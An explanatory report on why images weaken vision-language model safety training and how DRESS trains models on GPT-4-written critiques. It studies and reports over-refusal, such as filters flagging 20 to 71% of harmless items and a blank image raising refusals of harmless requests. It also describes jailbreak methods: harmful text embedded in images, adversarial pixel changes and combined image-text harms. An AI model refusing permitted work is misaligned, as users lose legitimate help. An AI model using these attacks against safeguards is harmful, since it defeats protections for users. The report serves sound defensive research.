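# Training vision-language models to resist jailbreaks with natural-language feedback

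## Why images weaken safety training

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to get an answer that this safety training should have prevented, and adding an image has often been an easy way to make one work. One remedy is further training, using example answers to copy, scores to maximise, or written comments on what was wrong with an answer and how to improve it. DRESS, from 2023, is an early example of a VLM trained on written comments.

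### The parts of a VLM

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) describes most VLMs as having three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. A projector, often just a two-layer network, converts those vectors into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the converted picture and the typed question as one sequence and writes the answer.

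The order of training matters more for safety than the wiring does. The language model comes first, and its developers train it, including its safety training, on text alone. Only then does someone attach an image encoder and train the projector on captioned pictures, keeping the other two parts frozen. Write $H_v$ for the encoder's output, $f_W$ for the projector with weights $W$, and $X_a$ for the caption. Training minimises

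$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\log P_{\Theta}(X_a \mid f_W(H_v))$$

which means it adjusts $W$ until the language model (with weights $\Theta$) gives the right caption a high probability. Nothing in this objective concerns harm. A photo of a weapon has to produce vectors that lead to the right caption, but those vectors need not land where the word "weapon" lands in a typed request. *FigStep* (2023), a study of attacks through images of text, reached the same diagnosis from the other end: the image vectors matched the text vectors in meaning but not in safety. A last stage trains the model on questions and answers about images, and the gap between the two kinds of vector survives it.

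### What an image does to refusals

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurement of this effect. It uses VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful text requests, each paired with a harmless photo that the request does not depend on. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open VLM, gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of the requests with the photo attached and to 1.91% with the text alone. Replacing the photo with a blank image still gave 56.87%, so what the picture showed hardly mattered. Replacing it with a written caption gave 5.52%, so the extra information did not explain the increase either. The effect was weaker on a second set, built from text jailbreaks that people had shared online, where the model gave unsafe answers to 21.52% of requests with an image and 12.73% without.

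One theory of why a blank image has this effect is that training on image tasks made the model forget its earlier safety training. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this theory to the researchers who built VLGuard, a safety dataset for VLMs. The theory fits the LLaVA results badly. The same weights that fail with a blank image refuse nearly all harmful requests without one, so the safety training is still there. Zou and colleagues also cite studies in which the language model inside a VLM had lost little of its safety.

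The better-supported theory is that an image moves the model's internal activations into a region that text-only safety training never covered. Zou and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of two VLMs to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It was about 90% accurate on text requests and about 65% accurate on requests with images. When trained on text and applied to requests with images, it labelled roughly 70% of the harmful ones as safe. The further an image pushed the activations in the "safe" direction, the more often the harmful request succeeded.

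That is a correlation, but there is interventional evidence too. Liu and colleagues estimated the shift that a meaningless image causes and corrected for it while LLaVA was running. The unsafe rate on VLSafe fell from 61.53% to 3.15% with no retraining, at a cost of about two points on each of two general tests. Yang and colleagues intervened earlier, with an extra penalty that pulls image vectors towards text vectors while the projector trains, and cut unsafe rates by up to 16.3%. I.e., a smaller gap made for a safer model, though this fix recovered less than the first one. (They also report a correlation of 0.71 between the size of the gap and the unsafe rate across models, but with so few models I would not lean on it.)

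LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and newer models behave differently. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent VLMs. Five of them refused more than 90% of directly harmful text requests, whether the image was harmful, blank or absent. That rate is probably inflated because the researchers had picked requests that models usually refuse in text, but adding a blank image still did not get these five models to comply with most of those requests.

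Refusals still depend on text. Li and colleagues also paired harmful images with one fixed, neutral question that asked for the steps of the activity shown. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across the models when the image was a harmful scene, and from 62% to 100% when it contained the harmful request as readable words. They found 48 to 130 neurons in each model that drive refusals of harmful text, and disabling them cut refusals of direct harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. The same search with harmful images found zero to nine neurons per model, and disabling those had little effect. Four of the ten models are natively multimodal, meaning that their developers did not add an image encoder to a finished language model. These four showed the same asymmetry, so the assembly order described above cannot fully explain it.

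### Four kinds of malicious input

If refusals depend mostly on text, it matters a great deal where the harm sits in an input.

The simplest attack pairs a plainly harmful text request with an ordinary photo, as in VLSafe. The text alone contains everything the model needs to refuse, and newer models have improved most on this kind of attack.

A second kind of attack puts the harmful text inside the image and pairs it with a harmless typed question that refers to it. The FigStep test set consists of harmful requests in this form. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) covers 13 scenarios with 5,040 image-text pairs and moves the harmful phrase of each question into an image, as a generated picture, written words, or both. For questions about illegal activity, the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 5.25% with text alone to 22.68% with a generated picture and 79.38% with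 written words.

The average over all 13 scenarios rose from 41.01% to 71.52% with written words, but it is harder to interpret because the scenarios include legal, financial and health advice, where the model already answered between 79% and 92% of the text-only questions. A defence can therefore improve its average by declining ordinary-sounding questions about health or money.

In the third kind, the attacker uses access to a model's internals to compute changes to an image's pixels that push the model towards a harmful answer. A person looking at the picture may not notice the changes. Zou and colleagues describe one such attack that searches for a single alteration that works across many prompts and images. The input may contain no harmful word or object for a filter to catch.

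The last kind combines an image and a text that are harmless separately but harmful together. If a user asks how to practise running here, the question is fine with a photo of a clean walkway, but with a photo taken at the edge of a cliff the model should warn the user. Zhou, Liu and colleagues give this example in *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024), which presents MSSBench, a set of 1,960 image-text pairs. Half the images make the request safe and half make it unsafe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the eight models they tested, handled 94.8% of the safe chat situations correctly but only 43.5% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o handled 19.8% of the unsafe ones correctly. SIUO, from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), has 167 handmade and 102 AI-assisted items of this kind, and its judges rate answers for effectiveness as well as safety. Thirteen of 15 models gave safe answers less than half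 the time.

"Malicious" is an imprecise word for these inputs, since the runner at the cliff means no harm. The failure is also different, because restoring a text-based refusal does not help when the text contains nothing to refuse. The model has to work out what will happen if the user follows its advice, and often the right answer is a warning rather than a refusal.

### Where a defence can sit

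*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides defences into those that act on the prompt, those that check the output and those that alter the model. An input filter screens a request before the model receives it. An output filter checks the answer and either blocks it or has the model generate another. A safety prompt is a standing instruction that the developer adds to each request. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these three defences, because they belong to the system around the model, whereas a model-level defence is in the weights themselves.

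*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) groups methods that correct activations at run time, like the one that brought LLaVA down to 3.15%, with fine-tuning because both act inside the model. This report does not count the run-time methods as model-level defences because they don't change the weights.

System-level defences can work well, but they can also block harmless content. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a filter that screens both requests and answers. Five rounds of filtering and regenerating improved safety by 40.9% on average. However, the better of the filter's two versions flagged 20% of harmless items as harmful, and a rival filter, Llama Guard 3 Vision, flagged 71% on the same test. Safety prompts cut attack success significantly on MM-SafetyBench, but Zou and colleagues note that defensive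 prompts often lead models to reject harmless requests.

Model-level training needs a signal, and three are common:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** gives the model an input and a good answer, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. For safety, the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal or a warning. The model learns by imitation, and nothing in the signal explains why the answer is good.
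- **Reward-based training** starts from comparisons. Annotators, human or AI, choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher, and reinforcement learning then pushes the VLM towards answers with higher scores. A single ranking forces annotators to trade safety against helpfulness, so Ji and colleagues collected the two preferences separately in BeaverTails-V, a dataset of image-and-question pairs in 20 categories of harm. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) puts it at about 30,000 training and 590 test examples.
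- **Natural-language feedback** is a written comment on the model's answer. A critique says what is good or bad in it, and refinement feedback says how to improve it. A low score looks the same whether the answer gave dangerous instructions or refused a harmless question, while a comment can tell the two apart. Turning the comment into a change in the weights is a separate problem, and different systems solve it differently.

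### Two costs to helpfulness

Safety training can make a model less helpful in two ways. Over-refusal means refusing or hedging on a harmless request. Capability loss means doing worse at ordinary tasks, such as reading a chart.

Researchers usually check for capability loss with general benchmarks. MMMU has college-level questions across many subjects that combine text and images. MMStar contains questions chosen because a model cannot answer them without the image. Testing for over-refusal requires harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those in MOSSBench.

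Benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether a model refuses harmless requests, because most benchmark questions are ones that no model would refuse. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent text requests to several VLMs with and without a blank image, and with no added defence. Adding the image raised refusals of harmless but sensitive requests, which in this sample all concerned deception or harassment, from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini. Refusals of neutral instructions stayed at 2% for both models, so a test with only neutral instructions would have missed the increase.

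The blank image lowered attack success on a matched harmful set by 5 to 18 points, whereas a blank image had the opposite effect on LLaVA-1.5. The drop was not universal, since attack success barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash and rose for two open models.

Refusals can also be mistaken for lost ability. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) told three VLMs to abstain whenever an answer was uncertain or not visible in the image. The models then declined many questions that they had answered from the same image without the instruction. The image still influenced their internal processing, and suppressing the activations linked to refusal brought answers back. Gupta and Chakraborty used a prompt, not safety training, so we can't tell from their result how often training has this effect. Still, a lower benchmark score may come from refusals, and a researcher has to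 read the answers to find out. Counting refusals alone would miss lost ability, since a model that misreads every chart but always answers would have no refusals to count.

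## DRESS: how its critiques and suggestions were made

Researchers used written criticism to make text-only models safer before anyone tried it on a VLM. The best-known method is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers start with a model trained only to be helpful. They ask it for something harmful, such as help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and it complies. They then tell the same model to point out what is harmful in its answer, and it writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they tell it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against the idea for those reasons.

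Each request goes through this cycle four times, each time with instructions from one of 16 written principles, which the researchers draw at random. They did this for 182,831 harmful requests and then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The criticism is used only to produce the rewritten answers and is left out of the training data, so each example is a request followed by a good answer, as in any supervised fine-tuning. A stage of reinforcement learning follows.

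The criticism step may not have helped much. Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a rewrite without a criticism first. Small models wrote less harmful answers when they criticised first, but for large models it made no noticeable difference. The largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but its rewritten answers were still generally less harmful than the originals. Presumably most of the improvement came from the instruction to remove harmful content.

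In DRESS, a VLM from 2023, a separate, stronger model writes the critiques. Because they stay in the training input, their accuracy matters more than it did in Constitutional AI, where a bad critique could still lead to a good answer and then be discarded.

### The starting model and its data

Researchers at SRI International and the University of Illinois built DRESS. The name stands for Dynamic Response Enhancement via Systematic Feedback, according to SRI's *Researchers develop an AI model that helps understand intent*. In *DRESS*, Chen, Sikka and colleagues (2024) aimed to use written feedback to make a model's answers more helpful, honest and harmless, and to teach the model to improve an answer when somebody tells it what to change.

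DRESS has the usual three parts. The image encoder is EVA-CLIP-Giant, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and the language model is Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. The projector between them is a single linear layer that starts from random weights. Chen and colleagues freeze the encoder and Vicuna's own weights, and add LoRA, a small set of extra weights inside the language model that takes little compute to train. Everything DRESS learns, including anything about safety, has to fit into the projector and these extra weights.

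Training began with 8 million captioned images. SFT on questions and answers followed, and the result was a working VLM called DRESS-ft, whose answers later received the comments. Most of the questions came from the LLaVA instruction data, which contains conversations about images and questions that need some reasoning. Chen and colleagues cut the conversations into single turns because one question rarely depended on the last. They give these totals:

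| Type of example | Used for SFT | Used for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 156,333 | 25,000 |
| Reasoning | 35,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful requests | 1,764 | 3,000 |
| All types | 193,097 | 33,000 |

They held back the 30,000 ordinary feedback questions under two rules: no image could appear twice, and nobody should be able to answer the question without seeing the image. (Their text puts the LLaVA examples left for SFT at 161,000, while the table has 191,333. The difference is almost exactly 30,000, so the table may count the held-back questions twice.)

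Each ordinary question received one set of comments on helpfulness and another on honesty (whether the answer fits the image). Each harmful request received comments on harmlessness only. This gives 63,000 annotated samples, the same number Chen and colleagues released. Harmful requests make up under 1% of the SFT examples and about 5% of the annotated samples, so safety was a small part of this training.

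### VLSafe

The LLaVA data had no safety examples, so Chen and colleagues made their own set, VLSafe. They took photos from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo write harmful requests to go with them. They chose this model because GPT-4 mostly refused to write such requests, even for testing, and open models without safety training reasoned less well. They refined their instruction to GPT-3.5-Turbo over several rounds, but have not published it, to prevent misuse. They then filtered the results in several more rounds, each removing items with one kind of fault. Filtering left 5,874 items, which they split at random into 4,764 for training and 1,110 for testing.

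Because the split is random, the test requests come from the same model, process and kind of photo as the training requests. A VLM can do well on the test by learning what GPT-3.5-Turbo's harmful requests look like. A good result shows that the VLM learned from the training, but it is weak evidence that the VLM resists other attacks.

The photos also contribute very little. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, ran a safety classifier on four test sets to see how often the text alone revealed the harm. The classifier labelled 91.35% of VLSafe's 1,110 items harmful with the photo, and 91.08% harmful both with and without it, so only three items were labelled harmful with the photo but not without it. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave very few unsafe answers to VLSafe requests sent without a photo.

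Hu and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on safety examples that contained no images. The share of its VLSafe answers that a judge rated safe rose from 25.32% to 99.64%, so a model can score almost perfectly on VLSafe without learning anything about dangerous images. VLSafe covers only the simplest kind of attack, and little in DRESS's data could teach the model about harmful words inside an image or about images and texts that are harmful only in combination.

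### GPT-4 as the annotator

People are slower and more expensive at writing comments than at giving scores or rankings, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write them. For each ordinary question, the procedure ran as follows:

1. DRESS-ft answered the question.
2. GPT-4 wrote a short reason for the score it was about to give. In early experiments, writing the reason first had made the scores more accurate.
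3. GPT-4 scored the answer from 1 to 4.
4. GPT-4 compared the answer with a reference answer from the LLaVA data and suggested how to improve it.
5. In a separate step, GPT-4 cut its reason down to between five and seven words.

The shortened reason is the critique, and the suggestion is the refinement feedback, which Chen and colleagues used as it stood.

GPT-4 wrote its comments without access to the images, using COCO's captions and object boxes, which record where each labelled object is in the picture. The prompt instructed GPT-4 not to mention these descriptions, so its comments read as though they were based on the image itself.

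GPT-4's reliance on descriptions of the image is a problem especially for the honesty comments. It was told to give a 4 to an answer that agreed completely with the descriptions, a 3 if certain details were unsupported, and a 2 if a significant amount were. If DRESS-ft correctly mentions a cloud that no caption or box records, GPT-4 can't tell the real cloud from an invented one, so it may mark the answer down, and the model may learn to leave out true details.

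Later annotators had access to the image itself. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to check and revise answers sentence by sentence against the picture. This avoids errors like the missing cloud, but GPT-4V sometimes describes things that are not in the picture, which introduces a different kind of error into its feedback.

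Relying on captions also limits DRESS's method to images that people have described in detail. Chen and colleagues suggest training a VLM on GPT-4's comments so that it could replace GPT-4 as the annotator for web images, whose captions omit most of what the images show.

### What a critique can teach and what a suggestion can

The two invented examples below show the difference. The pencil question and the answer to it come from SRI, but the comments do not.

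| Image, question and answer | Critique | Refinement feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs on a beach. Asked what they are doing, the model answers that both are chasing a ball. There is no ball. | Clear and relevant, but invents ball | Leave out the ball, and mention that one dog is swimming. |
| A sharp pencil. Asked whether it could hurt someone, the model answers that it is sharp and could. | Accurate, but ignores possible harmful intent | Explain that a pencil is for writing, and steer away from using it to hurt anyone. |

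A critique applies to an existing answer, and training on the two together can teach the model what an answer with an invented object looks like and how it differs from one that GPT-4 praised. The same fault occurs with thousands of other images, so what the model learns can apply to those too. But the model can't learn from the critique what the dogs were really doing.

The suggestion contains information from the reference answer, which GPT-4 could see when writing it. To learn from the suggestion, the model needs a second answer that follows the advice. It can then learn the general skill of revising an answer as requested. The suggestion is a poor label for the first answer, though, because advice to mention a swimming dog, for example, could follow either a nearly correct answer or a very bad one.

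Chen and colleagues use the critiques and scores to make answers more helpful, honest and harmless, and the suggestions to make the model better at revising.

For resistance to jailbreaks, this means the critiques should matter more than the suggestions. Someone trying to get harmful instructions out of a model will not follow up with advice on how to answer more responsibly, so the first answer has to be safe. A suggestion like the one about the pencil could still help indirectly, since the improved answer in the next turn shows the model how to stay useful without encouraging harm.

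A later paper, *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), puts both kinds of feedback into one comment. Trained people explained what was wrong or missing in model-written video captions and how to fix it. The trained models' performance depended directly on how accurate, complete and constructive these comments were. This result may not transfer from captioning to safety. If it does, DRESS's critiques have an obvious weakness, because seven words rarely leave room for more than one fault.

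### The safety comments

The prompt that Chen and colleagues published for harmlessness is quite different from the other two. It gives GPT-4 the request, the answer and a reference answer, but no captions or boxes. GPT-4 then has to judge whether the answer is harmful, yes or no, and write a suggestion. It does not have to give a reason or a score from 1 to 4.

Yet Chen and colleagues describe every example in the feedback set as having a score and a critique. They don't explain how the safety examples got theirs. Perhaps a "yes" became the lowest score and a "no" the highest, and GPT-4 condensed its suggestion into a critique, but this is a guess. Chen and colleagues also don't explain where the safety examples' reference answers came from. Those for ordinary questions come from the LLaVA data, which has no answers to VLSafe's requests.

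This gap matters because the main question about DRESS is whether written feedback makes a VLM safer than simpler signals do. If the safety critiques are detailed and specific to each answer, the model could learn things from them that a score could not convey. If they are a few stock phrases that stand for "harmful" and "harmless", they carry no more information than the yes-or-no judgment did, and it would be wrong to credit the language for any gain in safety.

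The prompt also does not distinguish a curt refusal from one that explains the danger, since both count as harmless. VLSafe consists of harmful requests by design, so GPT-4 had almost no occasion to criticise DRESS-ft for refusing an innocent one. The helpfulness comments were also unlikely to include this criticism, because they concern everyday questions about everyday photos, which a model has little reason to refuse.

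### Second and third attempts

Chen and colleagues had DRESS-ft revise first answers that scored 1 or 2, but not those that scored 3 or 4. For each revision, they gave DRESS-ft the question, its first answer and GPT-4's suggestion, and it wrote a new answer. GPT-4 then assessed the new answer in the same way as the first.

Often the revision was no better, because DRESS-ft had not been trained to act on advice. If the score stayed the same or fell, the researchers stopped asking for revisions and kept the failed one. If the score rose but only to 2 or 3, DRESS-ft got a new suggestion and another attempt. The last turn of every example is the reference answer, which automatically gets the top score and a favourable critique.

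An example can have up to four turns. The longest might contain a first answer that scores 1, a revision that scores 2, a second revision that scores 3, and then the reference answer. If the first revision fails to improve the score, both answers might score 2, and the reference answer would be the third turn.

The answers that didn't follow a suggestion are useful because each has a critique pointing out the failure. Without them, the training data would include suggestions that led to better answers but no examples of ignored suggestions. The jump to the reference answer is a bit artificial, since nobody wrote that answer in response to the suggestion. But GPT-4 wrote the suggestion by comparing the model's answer with the reference, so the reference is usually a fair example of an answer that follows it.

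In the notation of the paper, a finished example is

$$\{m_i,\; q_i,\; \{r_i^j,\; n_i^j,\; l_i'^{\,j},\; s_i^j\}_{j=1}^{k_i}\}$$

where $m_i$ is the image, $q_i$ the question and $k_i$ the number of turns. For each turn $j$ there is an answer $r$, a score $n$, a critique $l'$ and a suggestion $s$.

### How good the comments were

Chen and colleagues had three people check GPT-4's work on a sample of 300 items. The annotators scored each answer from 1 to 4 under the same guidelines as GPT-4. Their averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with GPT-4's, where 1 would mean that both put the answers in exactly the same order. The annotators also marked each critique and each suggestion as good or bad. By majority vote, they approved 91% of the critiques and 96% of the suggestions.

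These are good results for automatic annotation, and much better than Bai and colleagues' description of their model's criticisms would suggest. GPT-4 was a stronger model than theirs and had a reference answer to compare with. If the sample is representative, about 5,700 of the 63,000 critiques are still bad, and DRESS was trained on them too. The critiques did worse than the suggestions, perhaps because GPT-4 had to cut so much to get them down to seven words, although Chen and colleagues don't investigate the reason.

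A good-or-bad verdict is also a lenient test, because a critique that is vague, or that names one real fault and misses two others, could easily pass. Chen and colleagues report only overall figures, with no separate result for safety. If they drew the 300 items at random, somewhere between 14 and 27 of them concerned harmful requests, depending on whether they sampled from the 63,000 annotated samples or the 33,000 questions. With so few, the safety critiques could be much worse than average without much effect on the 91%.

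## DRESS: how a model learns from written feedback

However good a critique is, a trainer can't put it straight into the calculation that updates a model. Training changes the weights in small steps, and each step depends on how a number, the loss, would change if each weight were slightly different. A score fits into this easily. If $R$ is the score of an answer $r$ to a question $q$ about an image $m$, a basic reinforcement-learning step moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

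$$R \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(r \mid m, q)$$

The second factor is the gradient, the direction that increases the answer's probability fastest. A positive score makes the answer more probable, and a negative score makes it less probable. A written comment such as "invents ball" can't serve as the score because the gradient has to be multiplied by a number.

Turning the comment into a score avoids this problem but discards the detail that made the comment useful. *MulFeRL* (2026) instead shows the model the comment, lets it try again, and trains it on whether an automatic checker accepts the new attempt. That suits tasks like maths, where a program can check the answer.

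Conditional training keeps the comment as text and adds it to the model's input. Training then uses the probability of the answer given the question and the comment. This probability depends smoothly on the model's weights, so it has a gradient. The comment is a fixed input, like the question, so it doesn't need to be differentiated.

The simplest comment is a single label. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to rate each sentence or line of the training text, then put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. When they used the model, they put the "good" label at the start of its input.

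The earlier method closest to DRESS is Chain of Hindsight, from Hao Liu, Carmelo Sferrazza and Pieter Abbeel's *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023). They put a worse and a better answer into one sequence, each with a phrase marking it as bad or good, and trained a text model to predict the answers but not the phrases. Their phrases came from templates, whereas Chen and colleagues used critiques that GPT-4 wrote for each answer, and added images and suggestions.

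### The loss

Training starts from the weights of DRESS-ft. For turn $j$ of example $i$, the loss is

$$O_f = \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim D}\left[-\log P\left(r_i^j \;\middle|\; m_i,\; q_i,\; n_i^j,\; l_i'^{\,j},\; \{r_i^k, n_i^k, l_i'^{\,k}, s_i^k\}_{k<j}\right)\right]$$

- $r_i^j$ is the answer in this turn and the only thing the model has to predict. The term $-\log P$ shrinks as the answer becomes more probable.
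- $m_i$ and $q_i$ are the image and the question.
- $n_i^j$ is the score of this same answer, written as a word: bad, mediocre, good or excellent for 1 to 4.
- $l_i'^{\,j}$ is the critique of this same answer.
- The braces hold every earlier turn, with its answer, score word, critique and suggestion.
- $\mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim D}$ is the average over the feedback dataset $D$.

GPT-4 wrote the score and critique after reading the answer, but in training they come before it, so the model learns to write an answer that fits a given score and critique. The list excludes the suggestion from turn $j$ because it can only help with the next answer.

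Only the answers count towards the loss, so the model isn't trained to write critiques. That was probably wise, since the critiques are only five to seven words long. When Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a text model to predict brief comments on its answers, in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, its average accuracy on five maths tests fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Critique prediction may work better as a supplement to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) combines the two, on the grounds that a critique of a failed answer, unlike a score, shows where the mistake is.

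The full loss has a second term:

$$O = O_f + \alpha\, O_r, \qquad \alpha = 1$$

Here $O_r$ is the captioning loss from the first stage of training. Chen and colleagues included it, with the same weight as the feedback, to preserve what the model had learned about images. A version without it did worse at visual question answering.

DRESS calls this stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which is a bit misleading because the loss contains no reward to maximise. In practice, the stage is SFT with comments in the input. It differs from ordinary SFT mainly by keeping poor answers in the data and labelling them as poor.

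After training, GPT-4 is no longer used to judge answers, and the model hasn't yet written an answer to judge. Chen and colleagues therefore put the same prefix before every answer, which consists of the score word "excellent" and the critique "Nice response."

### A training example with two turns

This short example uses the photo of two dogs on a beach and invented wording. The first answer scores 3, so DRESS-ft does not revise it, and the reference answer comes next.

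| Position | Text | What it is | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (photo of two dogs on a beach) | Image | No |
| 2 | What are the dogs doing? | Question | No |
| 3 | good | Score word for the first answer | No |
| 4 | Clear and relevant, but invents ball | Critique of the first answer | No |
| 5 | Both dogs are chasing a ball. | First answer | **Yes** |
| 6 | Leave out the ball, and mention that one dog is swimming. | Refinement feedback | No |
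| 7 | excellent | Score word for the second answer | No |
| 8 | Accurate, and covers both dogs | Critique of the second answer | No |
| 9 | One dog is running and the other is swimming. | Second answer (the reference) | **Yes** |

The critique in position 4 changes what the model learns from position 5. The model learns to associate an answer like this with a complaint about an invented object, and it can apply that association to other photos. Without positions 3 and 4, the example would teach it to invent balls.

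At position 9, the model learns to use the refinement feedback in position 6 to write a better answer. Positions 7 and 8 indicate that this attempt succeeded. For a failed revision, they contain a low score word and a critical comment instead.

A user's first question puts the finished model at position 5, with the fixed praise in positions 3 and 4. In training, the only "excellent" answers at that point were DRESS-ft's own first answers that had scored 4, because reference answers always came in a later turn. If so, what DRESS knows about a good first answer to a harmful request comes largely from refusals that DRESS-ft could already give. The reference answers may still help indirectly, since all turns train the same weights. ("Nice response." may also be the stock critique that the reference answers received, which would strengthen that link.)

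### Why praise changes the answer

Luo and colleagues worked out what conditioning on praise does in the ideal case. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $o$ to request $x$, and $p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o)$ the probability that the critic responds with comment $c$. A model that has learned perfectly from pairs of answers and comments will give answer $o$ with probability

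$$P(o \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o)}{\sum_{o'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(o' \mid x)\; p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o')}$$

This is Bayes' rule. Conditioning on praise takes the starting model's answers and reweights each by how likely it is to earn that praise.

Suppose a model answers the same harmful request 1,000 times, and a critic praises some of the answers. This example uses only invented numbers and treats all praise as the same comment.

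| Answer | Times given | Share praised | Number praised | Share given praise | Share after one online round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 600 | 5% | 30 | 11% | 1% |
| Bare refusal | 300 | 50% | 150 | 56% | 48% |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 100 | 90% | 90 | 33% | 51% |

Of the 270 praised answers, 30 comply, so a model that imitates praised answers complies 11% of the time, down from 60%. The critic rates refusals with a safe alternative highest, but bare refusals remain more common because the starting model gave them three times as often. Reweighting alone could not teach a model to offer alternatives if it had never offered one.

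The last column shows the result of repeating the process. The model answers while conditioned on praise, the critic comments on these new answers, and the model trains on the new pairs. Each answer's weight is now its original frequency times the square of its chance of praise, and the safe alternative overtakes the bare refusal.

The critic's standards matter as much as the number of rounds. To judge harmlessness, DRESS asked GPT-4 only whether an answer was harmful. Such a critic might praise both bare refusals and refusals that offer an alternative 90% of the time. After the first stage, the model would comply in 8% of cases, give a bare refusal in 69% and offer an alternative in 23%. More rounds would not change the three-to-one ratio between the two kinds of refusal.

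Conditional training is closer to reinforcement learning than its loss suggests. Luo and colleagues prove that the reweighted distribution is also the solution to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\left[\log p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $c^+$ is praise and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model has moved from the starting one. The reward is the logarithm of the chance of praise, and the second term is the usual penalty for drifting. Conditional training gets to the same place by fitting examples, without anyone having to calculate the reward.

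They also suggest an advantage that the formula leaves out. A model that has seen one answer described as correct but wordy and another as brief but wrong may be able to combine the two descriptions when a prompt asks for something correct and brief. They compare this to image generators that can draw a surfing banana after seeing bananas and surfers separately. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not compare full comments with bare score words under the same method, so their results can't show how much the wording adds.

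### Results on text models

Luo and colleagues call a model of this kind a feedback-conditional policy. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a text model without instruction training. In the offline stage, the model wrote eight answers to each problem. They kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers, sampled one of each, and had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, comment on them. They then trained the model on every answer paired with its comment.

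In the online stage, each prompt included a positive comment drawn at random from those GPT-5-nano had written. The model answered, GPT-5-nano wrote a new comment on the answer, and the model trained on the answer paired with that new comment. If the model gave a wrong answer to a prompt with a positive comment, it trained on that answer with a critical comment instead.

The comparison methods learned from scores or from correctness alone. Rejection sampling keeps only correct answers and trains on those. GRPO is a common reinforcement-learning method that compares the scores of several answers to the same question. These are average accuracies:

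| Training | Signal | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Rejection sampling | Correctness | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline only | Comments | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | Scores | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | Correctness and scores | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline and online | Comments | 38.7% | 47.8% |

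With both stages, training on comments worked about as well as training on scores. The offline stage alone did slightly worse than rejection sampling and produced less than two of the nearly twelve points gained in maths. DRESS has only an offline stage, because all the model answers that GPT-4 commented on, including revisions, came from DRESS-ft rather than DRESS itself.

The comments did not have to be very good. In a separate comparison, precise comments like a professional reviewer's led to a maths score of 35.3%, and vague ones like an ordinary user's led to 32.8%. This is mildly encouraging for DRESS, whose critiques are very short.

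However, all these experiments tested text models on reasoning and following instructions. Luo and colleagues did not test images, harmful requests or jailbreaks, so the safety example above follows from their formula, not from an experiment.

### Harmful answers stay in the training data

DRESS keeps harmful answers as training targets, whereas ordinary safety supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leaves them out. The loss makes each harmful answer more probable when a low score and a critical comment precede it.

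The evidence for text models is mixed. On a set of maths problems, Luo and colleagues' model got 68.5% right when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained a wholly negative comment, compared with 63.8% for the starting model. Training on wrong answers therefore did not lower accuracy with praise, but it did teach the model to answer badly in response to negative comments.

Bad examples may be worth keeping in the training data if they are labelled. When Korbak and colleagues trained small text models from scratch, labelling toxic sentences cut the average toxicity of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing bad documents also worked well, but on two of three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried.

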